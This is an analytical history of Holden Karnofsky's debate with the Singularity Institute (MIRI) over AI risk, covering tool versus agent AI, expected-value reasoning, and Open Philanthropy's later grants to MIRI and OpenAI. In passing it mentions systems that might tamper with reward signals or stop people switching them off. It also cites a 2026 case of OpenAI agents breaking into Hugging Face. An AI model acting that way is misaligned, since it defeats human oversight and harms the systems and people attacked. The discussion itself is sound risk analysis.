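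GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky accepted many of the Singularity Institute's most controversial premises. He agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity, and that a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals are good for people, would be astronomically beneficial if someone built it first. But he doubted that the institute's work would help bring this about. Because he knew little about AI research, he gave his own intuition little weight and looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them for the same reasons he did.

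The representatives pointed to Thiel and to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, found nobody, and become a donor.

Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. He didn't think the mission strictly required any of these, but he reasoned that people with rare insight should be able to turn it into something impressive, and that trying to do so would test whether they had the insight. The representatives agreed about publications and prestigious affiliations, and said they were working on both. They had little to show partly because they kept changing direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had started to create a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem.

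They were more doubtful about commercial products, since useful knowledge about building AI could help someone build the dangerous kind. Karnofsky suggested sticking to harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. That advice looks worse now, because in 2017 Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

### Six weeks of email with a donor

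Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an exchange that began with a phone call in May, which Amodei joined, and continued by email until late June. Tallinn gave a double-digit percentage chance that an AI disaster kills us. He also gave at least a 10% chance that within twenty years someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people at every intellectual task. Karnofsky thought the AGI estimate sounded reasonable.

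Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether the institute's research would still matter when AGI arrived, and neither was arguing from a tiny probability of catastrophe. Karnofsky compared the research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, or even before anyone had built a computer. He expected that people working with specialised AI programs would redo it, much faster and better, before anyone needed it. Tallinn answered that he felt like a man with a terminal illness, who looks for a cure whether or not the time is ideal. He admitted that he knew little of the institute's research output. He thought its most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem, and that it had enough money for what it was doing.

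Tallinn compared the situation to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that the steps they thought would defuse it were the ones most likely to set it off. He suspected that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were too vague to apply to what actually happened.

Much of the correspondence was about an imaginary program that Karnofsky called the Google Maps AGI. The user gives it a goal. It predicts the results of each possible action from a fixed set of data, scores them and displays the best plan, but never carries the plan out. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software works like this and that AGI probably would too.

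Tallinn objected that the last step is easy to change. Someone could turn the adviser into an agent just by adding a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and performs that action. Karnofsky conceded that this would probably work. Tallinn then imagined several groups with competing programs, each under pressure to cut the time its program spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it very relevant, because the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win outright. He had never claimed that the program was safe in everyone's hands. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the program doing so by itself, and he didn't see how research on friendliness would help with that.

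In June, Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's view as the claim that, barring some other disaster, there was at least a 99% chance that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, *and* that it would have no harmful side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to build another kind. For all three conditions to hold with 99% probability, each needs a probability of about 99.7%. Tallinn gave the combination less than a 10% chance just for having "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering the other evidence.

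Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position. He thought the likeliest outcome was that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete. Another strong possibility was that everyone had the whole framework wrong. The Google Maps AGI took up most of what remained. On this view it is the institute's usefulness that needs many conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work has a 40% chance of surviving specialised AI, then a 50% chance that the framework is right, and then a 20% chance that AGI takes some form other than Google Maps. The chance that the work matters is

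0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4%

Each side could make the other's view look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. Karnofsky acknowledged that any prediction can be rephrased as a product of indefinitely many conditions. A fair comparison would also count the different ways the work could turn out useful, and neither side tried to quantify them.

Even 4% wouldn't have settled whether to donate. If the donor in the running example had left it out, adding it would raise the cost per life from $25 to $625, which would still be eight times as cost-effective as malaria nets.

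Near the end of his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky suggested that they disagreed less about computer science than about how to handle uncertainty and how people would choose to use a powerful program. Tallinn saw little value in analysing this, because their different probabilities for the Google Maps scenario were enough to explain why they valued the institute differently. Karnofsky seems right about the Google Maps AGI at least, since both thought that someone could probably turn it into an agent but disagreed about whether anyone would.

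### The three objections

Karnofsky published his conclusions in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on Less Wrong in May 2012. GiveWell's staff agreed not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments. Because the post was so long, a reader reposted it in parts, such as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, so each could be discussed separately.

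Karnofsky objected first that a Friendly AI would itself be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the institute had written a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and had a formal argument that a machine maximising it would be good for humanity. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument, he put the chance of disaster when the machine was switched on above 90%. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values, translated the right ones into mathematics incorrectly, or given the machine a faulty picture of the world whose errors show only once it has begun to change things.

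He said he had no tight argument for the 90% figure, which is a guess about a machine that nobody has built. The principle behind it has much better support. Engineers know that complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan allowed for no trial run.

His second objection was a more polished version of the Google Maps argument. An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and then takes it, while a "tool" does the same calculation but explains the action and its likely results to a person. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can leave the action out. Karnofsky thought such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and could help so much in working out how to make agents safe that all earlier research on the subject would become irrelevant. He complained that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility in public and seemed to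 assume that any AGI would be an agent.

This disagreement was about AI itself, and it led to his most serious charge. If tools are safer than agents and the institute encourages people to build agents, its work increases the risk. A donor who believed this would have to reject the institute, and larger stakes would strengthen the case for doing so.

The third objection was that the institute's scenario needs many conditions to hold, in particular a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI, with nothing in between that transforms the subject. Karnofsky thought there was more than a 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. This figure also rests on weak evidence, since he argued mainly that "we know very little about the course of future artificial intelligence", which is as good a reason to doubt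 his estimate as to doubt the institute's scenario.

The two figures give the institute less than a 10% chance of being relevant and, if it is relevant and builds its machine, less than a 10% chance of a good result. Their product is below 1%, but that isn't enough to rule out a donation on a simple expected-value calculation. One per cent of Salamon's eight lives per dollar is still a life for $12.50, or 400 times as good as nets. So Karnofsky's case depended on the possibility of harm, the quality of the organisation, and his refusal to let a huge number outweigh everything else.

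### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky thought a donor to the institute had to put heavy weight on the general competence of its staff, because it was trying something new, whereas a charity that hands out bed nets repeats something that has worked before. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, which the reader also reposted, contains his complaints in full.

Karnofsky's easiest complaint to check was that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. He hadn't found a satisfactory public explanation. He also thought the institute published few papers for its size. Its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, popular books and rationality training, although the institute's purpose was to develop safe AI or a theory of it.

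Karnofsky was still unimpressed by the Singularity Institute's endorsements. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported it, but he had seen no statement from either that agreed with its specific views. After watching their talks, he thought they disagreed with those views. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

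The institute's supporters often implied that they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but he noted that someone can write good essays about basketball without being able to play. He would have been more impressed by successful companies, major awards or clear innovations. He worried that people who overrate their own rationality will blame disagreement on other people's irrationality and hire only those who already agree with them.

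These are judgements too, but readers could check most of them against public facts. Karnofsky also listed points in the institute's favour, including the staff's sincerity and new leaders who seemed interested in transparency.

He also warned about choosing the wrong reference class. People imagining what a charity might achieve tend to think of organisations they have heard of, which are mostly successful. A donor who does this will start with too high a prior for an obscure organisation with an apparently poor record.

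### "But if there's even a chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money because its goal was so important, even if its arguments were weak, its staff unimpressive and its chance of success tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his 2011 posts, which argued for shrinking expected-value estimates based on weak evidence.

Karnofsky gave a simpler answer in the 2011 interview. He wouldn't endorse a project unless it was credible and had a workable approach, as well as an enormous goal. This is closer to the later idea of capping the weight of uncertain arguments than to shrinkage, because the size of the goal can't make up for failing the other two tests. The institute's representatives agreed, and said that other people might use Pascal's mugging to defend the institute, but the institute didn't. In the Singularity Institute post,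 Karnofsky added that Michael Vassar, another prominent person at the institute, rejected the argument, as Yudkowsky had. So the donors who found it persuasive were defending the institute with an argument that the institute itself rejected.

Karnofsky considered reducing catastrophic risks a promising cause and had put it on GiveWell's research agenda. But he didn't accept that donors who care about a cause should support an organisation because it is the only one working on it. He suggested that such donors put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they can recommend grants later, and make clear that they meant it for existential risk. Money held this way would give the institute, or a future competitor, a reason to do better. He promised to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words, and said that more impressive achievements or endorsements could also change his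 mind.

### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser, who had been executive director for less than a year, read a draft before Karnofsky published it. He said the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the organisation's past, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

In a reply that summer, Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague. It lacked impressive endorsements and, as far as he knew, hadn't tried very hard to get them. He thought that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. When he took the job and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He reported that the institute had won court judgments against two former employees over the theft, had recovered several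 thousand dollars so far, and now had several people checking its accounts. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either.

Muehlhauser defended the emphasis on blogs and conferences. He argued that a research team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that until recently too few people had cared about the problem to supply either. He also thought that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one.

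Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disputed most of the claims about AI. They agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but Muehlhauser argued that not attempting it was worse, because someone would then build an unfriendly one. He thought the first objection therefore failed unless tools offered a safer alternative. Yudkowsky didn't rule out some difference in safety, but he denied that tools were much safer. He thought the hard part was understanding what a piece of mathematics will do when it runs in the real world, and that calling the program a tool doesn't make this much easier. He also noted that many prominent people in the field had proposed obvious solutions to the problem, and that hardly any of them had proposed tool AI. That partly excuses the institute for not having answered the proposal, but it doesn't show that tool AI is a bad idea.

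Muehlhauser's stronger argument was that teams have an incentive to build agents, because agents are more useful than tools. Even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, the seventh may build an agent. In the comments, a system administrator made a similar point from experience. Whenever one of their programs had answered a question reliably for a while, they let it act on the answer to save themselves the trouble.

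Muehlhauser responded to the objection about the long chain of conditions by saying that the argument for working on AI risk doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He reduced it to four claims: machines will eventually do most tasks, they won't necessarily do what we like, there are things we can do to improve the odds, and we should do them now. Assigning each claim a probability of 80% and multiplying would give 41% for all four. Muehlhauser didn't use those numbers, but he said the institute considered the probability of a large impact "not tiny".

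The four claims support the field more than they support the institute. Karnofsky made much the same criticism in his response, saying that Muehlhauser's case for AI as the most important existential risk showed how good it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. He also noticed that the replies had broadened the institute's mission. It now aimed to employ experts who would work on whatever reduced the risk, rather than to design one kind of safe machine. This weakened his objections to the particular design, but he raised the standard that the staff had to meet, because a broad mission requires donors to trust the people much more than a narrow task, where they can hold the organisation to account for its results.

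Karnofsky guessed that two of the remaining disagreements came from deep differences in worldview related to the debate over Pascal's mugging. He rejected the claim that extinction would be so great a loss that reducing its risk should dominate all altruistic decisions. He also thought donors should compare the institute with every charity that asks for money, while its defenders compared it with the few others that worked on AI risk. If the cause is worth thousands of times more than any other, donors should fund its best organisation even if it is mediocre. But a good charity that hands out nets can be a better choice if there is a limit on how much weight uncertain claims about the cause can carry.

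Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to Less Wrong, asked what kind of organisation would meet Karnofsky's standard, and how likely it was to appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money. It was a good question, because waiting helps only if such an organisation eventually appears. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that reported on the Hugging Face attack in 2026, appeared only about a decade after the debate.

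In *01 16 2014 conversation on existential risk*, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) returned to the question of how much extinction should matter. Muehlhauser had recently guessed at Karnofsky's views and got them wrong. Karnofsky said the right thing to care about was global catastrophic risks, which include disasters some people would survive, rather than existential risks.

The two labels can lead to very different calculations. A disaster that kills everybody is only slightly worse than one that kills 99% of people if a donor counts only people now alive, but vastly worse if the donor also counts everyone who might live later. Karnofsky could therefore agree that work on such disasters was important while rejecting the argument that his hosts considered most important.

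### How the assessment looks now

Karnofsky didn't describe cluster thinking until 2014, but by its standards the institute's quality was his best evidence. As an example with invented scores, a donor in 2012 might have given the institute's quality 6 points in favour of nets, and treated that score as highly robust because the executive director accepted most of the criticism. Salamon's estimate would count for 1 point in the institute's favour after the cap. The donor would then favour nets by 6 points to 1, even with no opinion about AI and without considering any other perspective.

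Expert opinion deserved less weight than Karnofsky gave it in 2011. Tallinn had found that AI developers weren't necessarily aware of the problem, and people who haven't heard an argument haven't rejected it. Grace's survey of AI researchers, from more than a decade later, is better evidence of expert opinion, but only about the size of the risk.

One important part of Karnofsky's picture of how AI would develop now looks wrong. He thought programmers would probably have to understand general intelligence and write it down before they could build it. He wrote to Tallinn that a program could teach itself chess by trial and error, but would need a perfect simulation of the world to learn general intelligence the same way. Today's leading systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text, and their developers can't explain in detail how the systems work. This opacity also undermines his hope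 that a tool's reasoning would be transparent to people.

Karnofsky was half right about tools. The first widely used language models worked rather like the Google Maps AGI, giving an answer and leaving a person to decide what to do with it. Developers then connected the models to other software and ran them in a loop so they could act, which is essentially Tallinn's master program. Karnofsky had expected responsible developers to wait until they were very sure this was safe. Muehlhauser had worried about a careless seventh team, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the leading developers.

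Amodei's doubts about the framework have held up better. Nobody writes a utility function by hand for a modern language model, so a proof that such a function is friendly would have little to apply to. Karnofsky also noted in 2012 that if AGI came from a black box that nobody had designed in detail, most friendliness theory would be useless. But he put a probability of more than 90% on the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals turning out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant, which now looks much too confident. For example, when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it tried to find out what goals the agents were pursuing.

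The charge that the institute increased the risk is harder to judge. Companies had commercial reasons to build agents regardless of what the institute wrote, and none has built the kind the institute had in mind, an agent with a utility function that its designers had proved safe.

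## Why the critic later funded AI risk work

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute was later renamed MIRI, and between 2016 and 2020 it received about $14.6 million in general support from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy when those grants began.

The critic's own account mostly supports the view that he kept his method and changed its inputs, rather than dropping the method. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016), he wrote that his views had changed gradually as he observed new things, and that he hadn't discovered any glaring fallacy in his old ones.

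### What the experts' silence meant

The argument about tools and agents took up much of the 2012 critique, but Karnofsky was first put off by MIRI's lack of endorsements from relevant experts. He assumed that any topic this important would have a community of experts, and that if they ignored MIRI, they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. The tool argument was his best guess at what they were.

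Karnofsky then got to know more of the researchers. In December 2012 GiveWell (2012) compiled notes of a conversation with Amodei, Steinhardt, the computer scientist Paul Christiano and five others. In October 2013 Karnofsky brought Amodei and Steinhardt to a meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, and MIRI later published the transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing. Yudkowsky wanted to design AI to be safe from the ground up. Steinhardt thought people could add safety later, with more technical work. Amodei described an opaque vision system of the kind Google might build within 10 or 20 years, and doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous. They were objecting more to MIRI's plan than to the idea that AI could be a threat.

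Karnofsky also heard from friends in the field that most of their colleagues weren't interested in MIRI's topics, or feared that discussing them would look unserious. These colleagues didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. By June 2014 he guessed that people were neglecting a problem they might usefully work on. In the cluster-thinking post that month, he admitted he had underrated how much work lay behind some arguments about global catastrophes.

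Karnofsky was most surprised by the response to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was much like MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead, it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

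Karnofsky decided that no existing field had the relevant expertise, which is evidence more about the experts than about AI. In the donor's scoring table, this conclusion would take points away from malaria nets without adding many to the AI risk grant.

### The other changes

Karnofsky's 2016 account and his public case for the cause that year describe several other changes, which bear on different parts of the decision.

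| What changed | When | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers turned out not to have strong unpublished counterarguments | 2013 to early 2015 | Outside view |
| Advances in machine learning made agents look easier to build than tools, and transparency harder to achieve | 2012 to 2015 | Evidence for the risk |
| Powerful AI seemed likely to arrive sooner | 2015 | Evidence for the risk |
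| MIRI became more focused and better run | 2012 to 2015 | Evidence that money helps |
| Researchers described technical problems that people could already work on | By May 2016 | Evidence that money helps |
| Effective altruists had thought about these issues more carefully than he had supposed | 2013 to 2016 | Outside view |
| Speculative projects had succeeded more often than he expected | By 2016 | Outside view |

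The second row gives the strongest reason, because it concerns AI itself rather than people's opinions of it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward, so the result is already a kind of agent. In 2012, Karnofsky recognized that agents might be easier to build than tools but thought this unlikely.

The last row amounts to a wider prior. Karnofsky and his colleagues had reviewed 100 claimed successes in philanthropy and found more impressive ones than he expected, many of them close to the founders' original plan. A list of successes can't show how many similar projects failed. He had considered this, but thought a few large foundations had too many successes for luck to explain.

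In the running example, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude gives an unexamined grant about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being at least 100 times as good as malaria nets. If evidence like this persuades the donor to raise the standard deviation to 1.0, the chance becomes about 1 in 44, and the adjusted median for the AI risk grant rises from 1.7 to 5.1 times the benchmark.

Karnofsky also decided to require less proof before concluding that people were ignoring a strange idea because they hadn't engaged with it, and to spend more time investigating such ideas. This weakened regression to normality, but he didn't abandon it. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it was logical and had no obvious flaw, and that people with little time could very reasonably give to GiveWell's top charities.

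### AI risk becomes a priority

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (6 May 2016), Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He was concerned with "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky published the same month, gave the reasons. It judged the cause by its importance, its neglect by others and the scope for useful work. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness" and at least 1% with high robustness, so he was now applying robustness, the central idea of the 2014 post, to a numerical estimate. Both figures are lower bounds. Beckstead had once suggested a lower bound for the institute's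 chance of success, but Karnofsky had felt unable to name one. The new figures cover only the chance that the technology arrives. They don't show whether a grant would make it safer.

He was less alarmed than MIRI. He expected AI to do far more good than harm, and thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely because people would take precautions. But he thought the stakes were high enough to more than make up for a low probability of success, such as a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years. This was close to the reasoning he had criticised in 2011, except that he now thought the 10% had some support.

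His main reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance. He had once told Tallinn that it was like designing Facebook before the internet. He became less doubtful partly because current methods were more likely to be relevant to transformative AI if it might arrive within 20 years. He had also learned of specific problems that researchers could already study. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward might learn to tamper with the signal that reports the reward, and to stop people from switching the system off.

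Open Philanthropy's staff had asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics of AI risk, and had held 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on the question. A few prominent people who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample was probably less sceptical than the field as a whole.

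Karnofsky listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations. He also warned that publicity about AI risk could lead to hasty regulation and turn researchers against the subject. For the first year, he committed senior staff time more than money.

### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was for $500,000 over one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as the largest grant it had received. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. The results came from MIRI's main research programme, which studied abstract questions such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to prove. Two of four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews,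 and Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one paper a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

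Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave $500,000, partly because its assessment could be wrong and few people were qualified to make one. It also wanted more researchers in the field, thought MIRI deserved support for its early and detailed description of the problem of giving AI the right values, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. One of its reservations was that it believed MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

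MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that valuable work would impress 10% of reviewers and worthless work 2%. An unimpressed reviewer then lowers the odds that the work is valuable by only about 8%, while an impressed one multiplies them by five.

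The next year, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of one of MIRI's results, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it thought the case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" was now "much more robust". It awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, more in total than the amount it had refused a year earlier.

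One enthusiastic reviewer is less persuasive if the funder has already consulted many others. With the same invented numbers, one impressed reviewer alone multiplies the odds by 5, but one impressed reviewer and nine unimpressed ones multiply them by only about 2.3. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it wouldn't normally make a comparable grant because of one such review, and it also relied on its earlier reasons.

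| Year | General support | Period | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong reservations about the research, outweighed by other benefits |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive outside review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | A committee's combined judgement |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | A committee's combined judgement |

Open Philanthropy saw much the same advantages and drawbacks in the last two grants as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives no new assessment of the research. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant covered about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

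### A grant whose effect could be negative

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the main benefit would come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on safety.

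Critics questioned the size of the grant and whether it would make AI safer. Hoffman wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI's real gain was the funder's endorsement. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that OpenAI drew attention and resources away from organisations such as MIRI by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence. Others worried that the money would speed up AI development and leave less time to make it safe.

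Years later, people still disagreed about what the $30 million had changed. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. This participant thought OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant, but would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019.

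Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI could otherwise afford 100 draws, 30 more would raise the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. If it could otherwise afford 1,000, 30 more would make almost no difference. The first participant thought this was a bad analogy because investors also back research companies that reach smaller milestones.

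Karnofsky's influence on the board is just as hard to measure. The first participant said that he had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that it is hard to tell what effect a director has.

OpenAI became one of the leading AI developers, so Open Philanthropy was right about its importance. This makes the grant's effect larger but doesn't show whether that effect was good. Suppose the donor in the running example thinks there is a 55% chance that the grant lowers the risk and a 45% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved falls from 400,000 to 40,000, or $250 per life saved. If the two chances are reversed, the grant is expected to cause 40,000 deaths. The donor can't determine which chances are right by shrinking the estimate on a log scale or capping the weight of uncertain arguments.

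### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. The Amodei siblings went on to co-found Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy.

In his 2016 account, Karnofsky mentioned another housemate, Beckstead, who was the main investigator for the first MIRI grant. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had only a minor influence on his views, though outsiders can't check this.

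The ties raise the most serious questions about the OpenAI grant, which went to the employer of two of his housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law. They don't explain the MIRI grants well, since the advisers mostly had a low opinion of MIRI's research. But the ties also make the advisers' opinions less independent than they look. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.5, four advisers are about as informative as 1.6 independent ones. The academics who reviewed MIRI's papers gave some outside evidence, though Open Philanthropy used their reviews to judge progress and relied on its own advisers to judge whether the research mattered.

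### Worldview diversification and hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy applied the older ideas to its grantmaking through two policies. One is worldview diversification, in which a funder divides its money among moral outlooks it finds plausible. For example, one share might go to helping people alive today, another to animals and a third to future generations.

The idea resembles the approach in the 2014 post, where GiveWell was considering animal suffering, global catastrophes, American intellectual-property law and global health without settling the moral questions that could make one of them clearly best. A fixed share works like a cap. If a donor reserves a third of $10 million for future generations, AI risk can get at most about $3.3 million from that share, whether its advocates claim it is 200 or 40,000 times as good as malaria nets. The policy therefore has the weakness that Wiblin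 found in caps, because the shares stay the same even when far more is suddenly at stake under one outlook.

The policy fits less well with the method in the 2011 post, in which a donor shrinks each estimate and can then pick the best. In the running example, the AI risk grant had an adjusted mean of 3.1 times the benchmark, so $10 million would save 6,200 expected lives, compared with 4,100 if the money were split equally between the grant and nets. A large funder has a practical reason to accept some of this loss, because the last million dollars in a small field usually achieves less than the first. There is also a moral reason, because someone who doubts that future people count as much as present ones can't remove that doubt by collecting better data, as they could with an error in an estimate.

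Hits-based giving means accepting many failures to get a few very large successes. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, each with a 5% chance of doing as much good as $50 million spent on nets. On average the portfolio does 2.5 times as much good as nets, but it has a 36% chance of failing completely. Hits-based giving is consistent with Karnofsky's earlier position, since he had never objected to low probabilities that he had reason to trust.

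The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the estimated 5% chance of success. If the true chance is 1%, the same portfolio does half as much good as nets. Even if all 20 grants failed, the funder would have little idea which figure was right, because that result is only 2.3 times as likely at 1% as at 5%. Looking for the largest possible successes also makes a funder especially vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. Karnofsky's 2014 rule for new ideas offers some protection, because it favours bets that help people test the idea. The published reviews of MIRI's papers helped people do this more than unrestricted support does.

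### Did the method work, or did it allow anything?

An admirer of the method can point out that Karnofsky said in 2012 what might change his mind, including better endorsements. In 2014 he advised people to persuade a cluster thinker by making their arguments more robust. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI a small grant when the case was weak and a larger one when an expert strengthened it. It never let astronomical estimates determine its grants, as a donor who accepted Salamon's figure of eight lives saved per dollar would have. Its four grants to MIRI totaled less than half of its grant to OpenAI.

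One could object that the weights were vague enough to justify either verdict, since nobody had written down beforehand how much one good review should count. Karnofsky had treated the experts' silence as a reason to doubt MIRI, but three years later he treated much the same silence as a sign that the problem was neglected. Open Philanthropy's advisers were sceptical of the research in both 2016 and 2017, but the second grant was more than seven times as large as the first.

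The admirer has the better case on whether to take AI risk seriously. Karnofsky's assumption about the experts implied that they would dismiss *Superintelligence*, and they didn't, although he would be more convincing if he had published that prediction in advance. The critic has the better case on the amounts, because nothing in the 2011 or 2014 posts implies that MIRI should have received $500,000 in 2016 instead of nothing or $1.5 million a year. From 2019 a committee set the amounts by combining its members' judgements, and outsiders can't check those judgements against a formula.

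## How evaluators now handle weak estimates

GiveWell publishes many of the corrections it makes to its estimates, so outsiders can check its judgements more easily than those of a grant committee. It set out its general policy in December 2023, after several entrants in a contest for criticism of its work urged it to model uncertainty more fully.

### Correcting the inputs

GiveWell lowers the individual inputs that it considers too optimistic, combines the inputs, and ranks programmes by the resulting best guess, without shrinking the final cost-effectiveness figures. For example, it takes the measured effect of seasonal malaria medicine nearly at face value because several good randomised trials agreed. It keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements on child deaths, and only 13% of the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income.

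The deworming result comes from a single trial in Kenya, which found that treated children later had about 10% more income. GiveWell's researchers would have expected about 1%, as Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explained, and after seeing the trial their best guess was 1.4%. The trial's pooled effect was 10.9%, so in terms of the shrinkage formula

1.4 = 1 + w × (10.9 − 1)

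and the weight on the trial, w, is about 0.04. That is the weight a donor would give to an estimate whose error is about five times as wide as the prior. GiveWell reached its figure informally, without specifying either distribution.

The adjustment cuts larger estimates by more, so the 87% cut is not a fixed discount. Researchers measured incomes about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and the effect was largest in the first survey. When Cohen adjusted each survey separately, he kept 7% of the first effect, 8% of the second and 19% of the third. The first effect was about 3.5 times the third before the adjustment, but only about a quarter larger afterward. In 2011, Karnofsky had wanted corrections to work this way.

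Cohen made these separate adjustments because another evaluator, the Happier Lives Institute, had pointed out that the benefit might fade. GiveWell gave equal weight to the possibility that the apparent decline was real and the possibility that it was noise, and lowered its estimate of the total benefit by 10%. A commenter from the institute welcomed the change but noted that the estimate still depended on judgement about one noisy study.

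GiveWell continued to fund deworming even after these cuts. In May 2025 it recommended another $1.4 million, though this included a final year of support for programmes in Kenya and one province of Pakistan.

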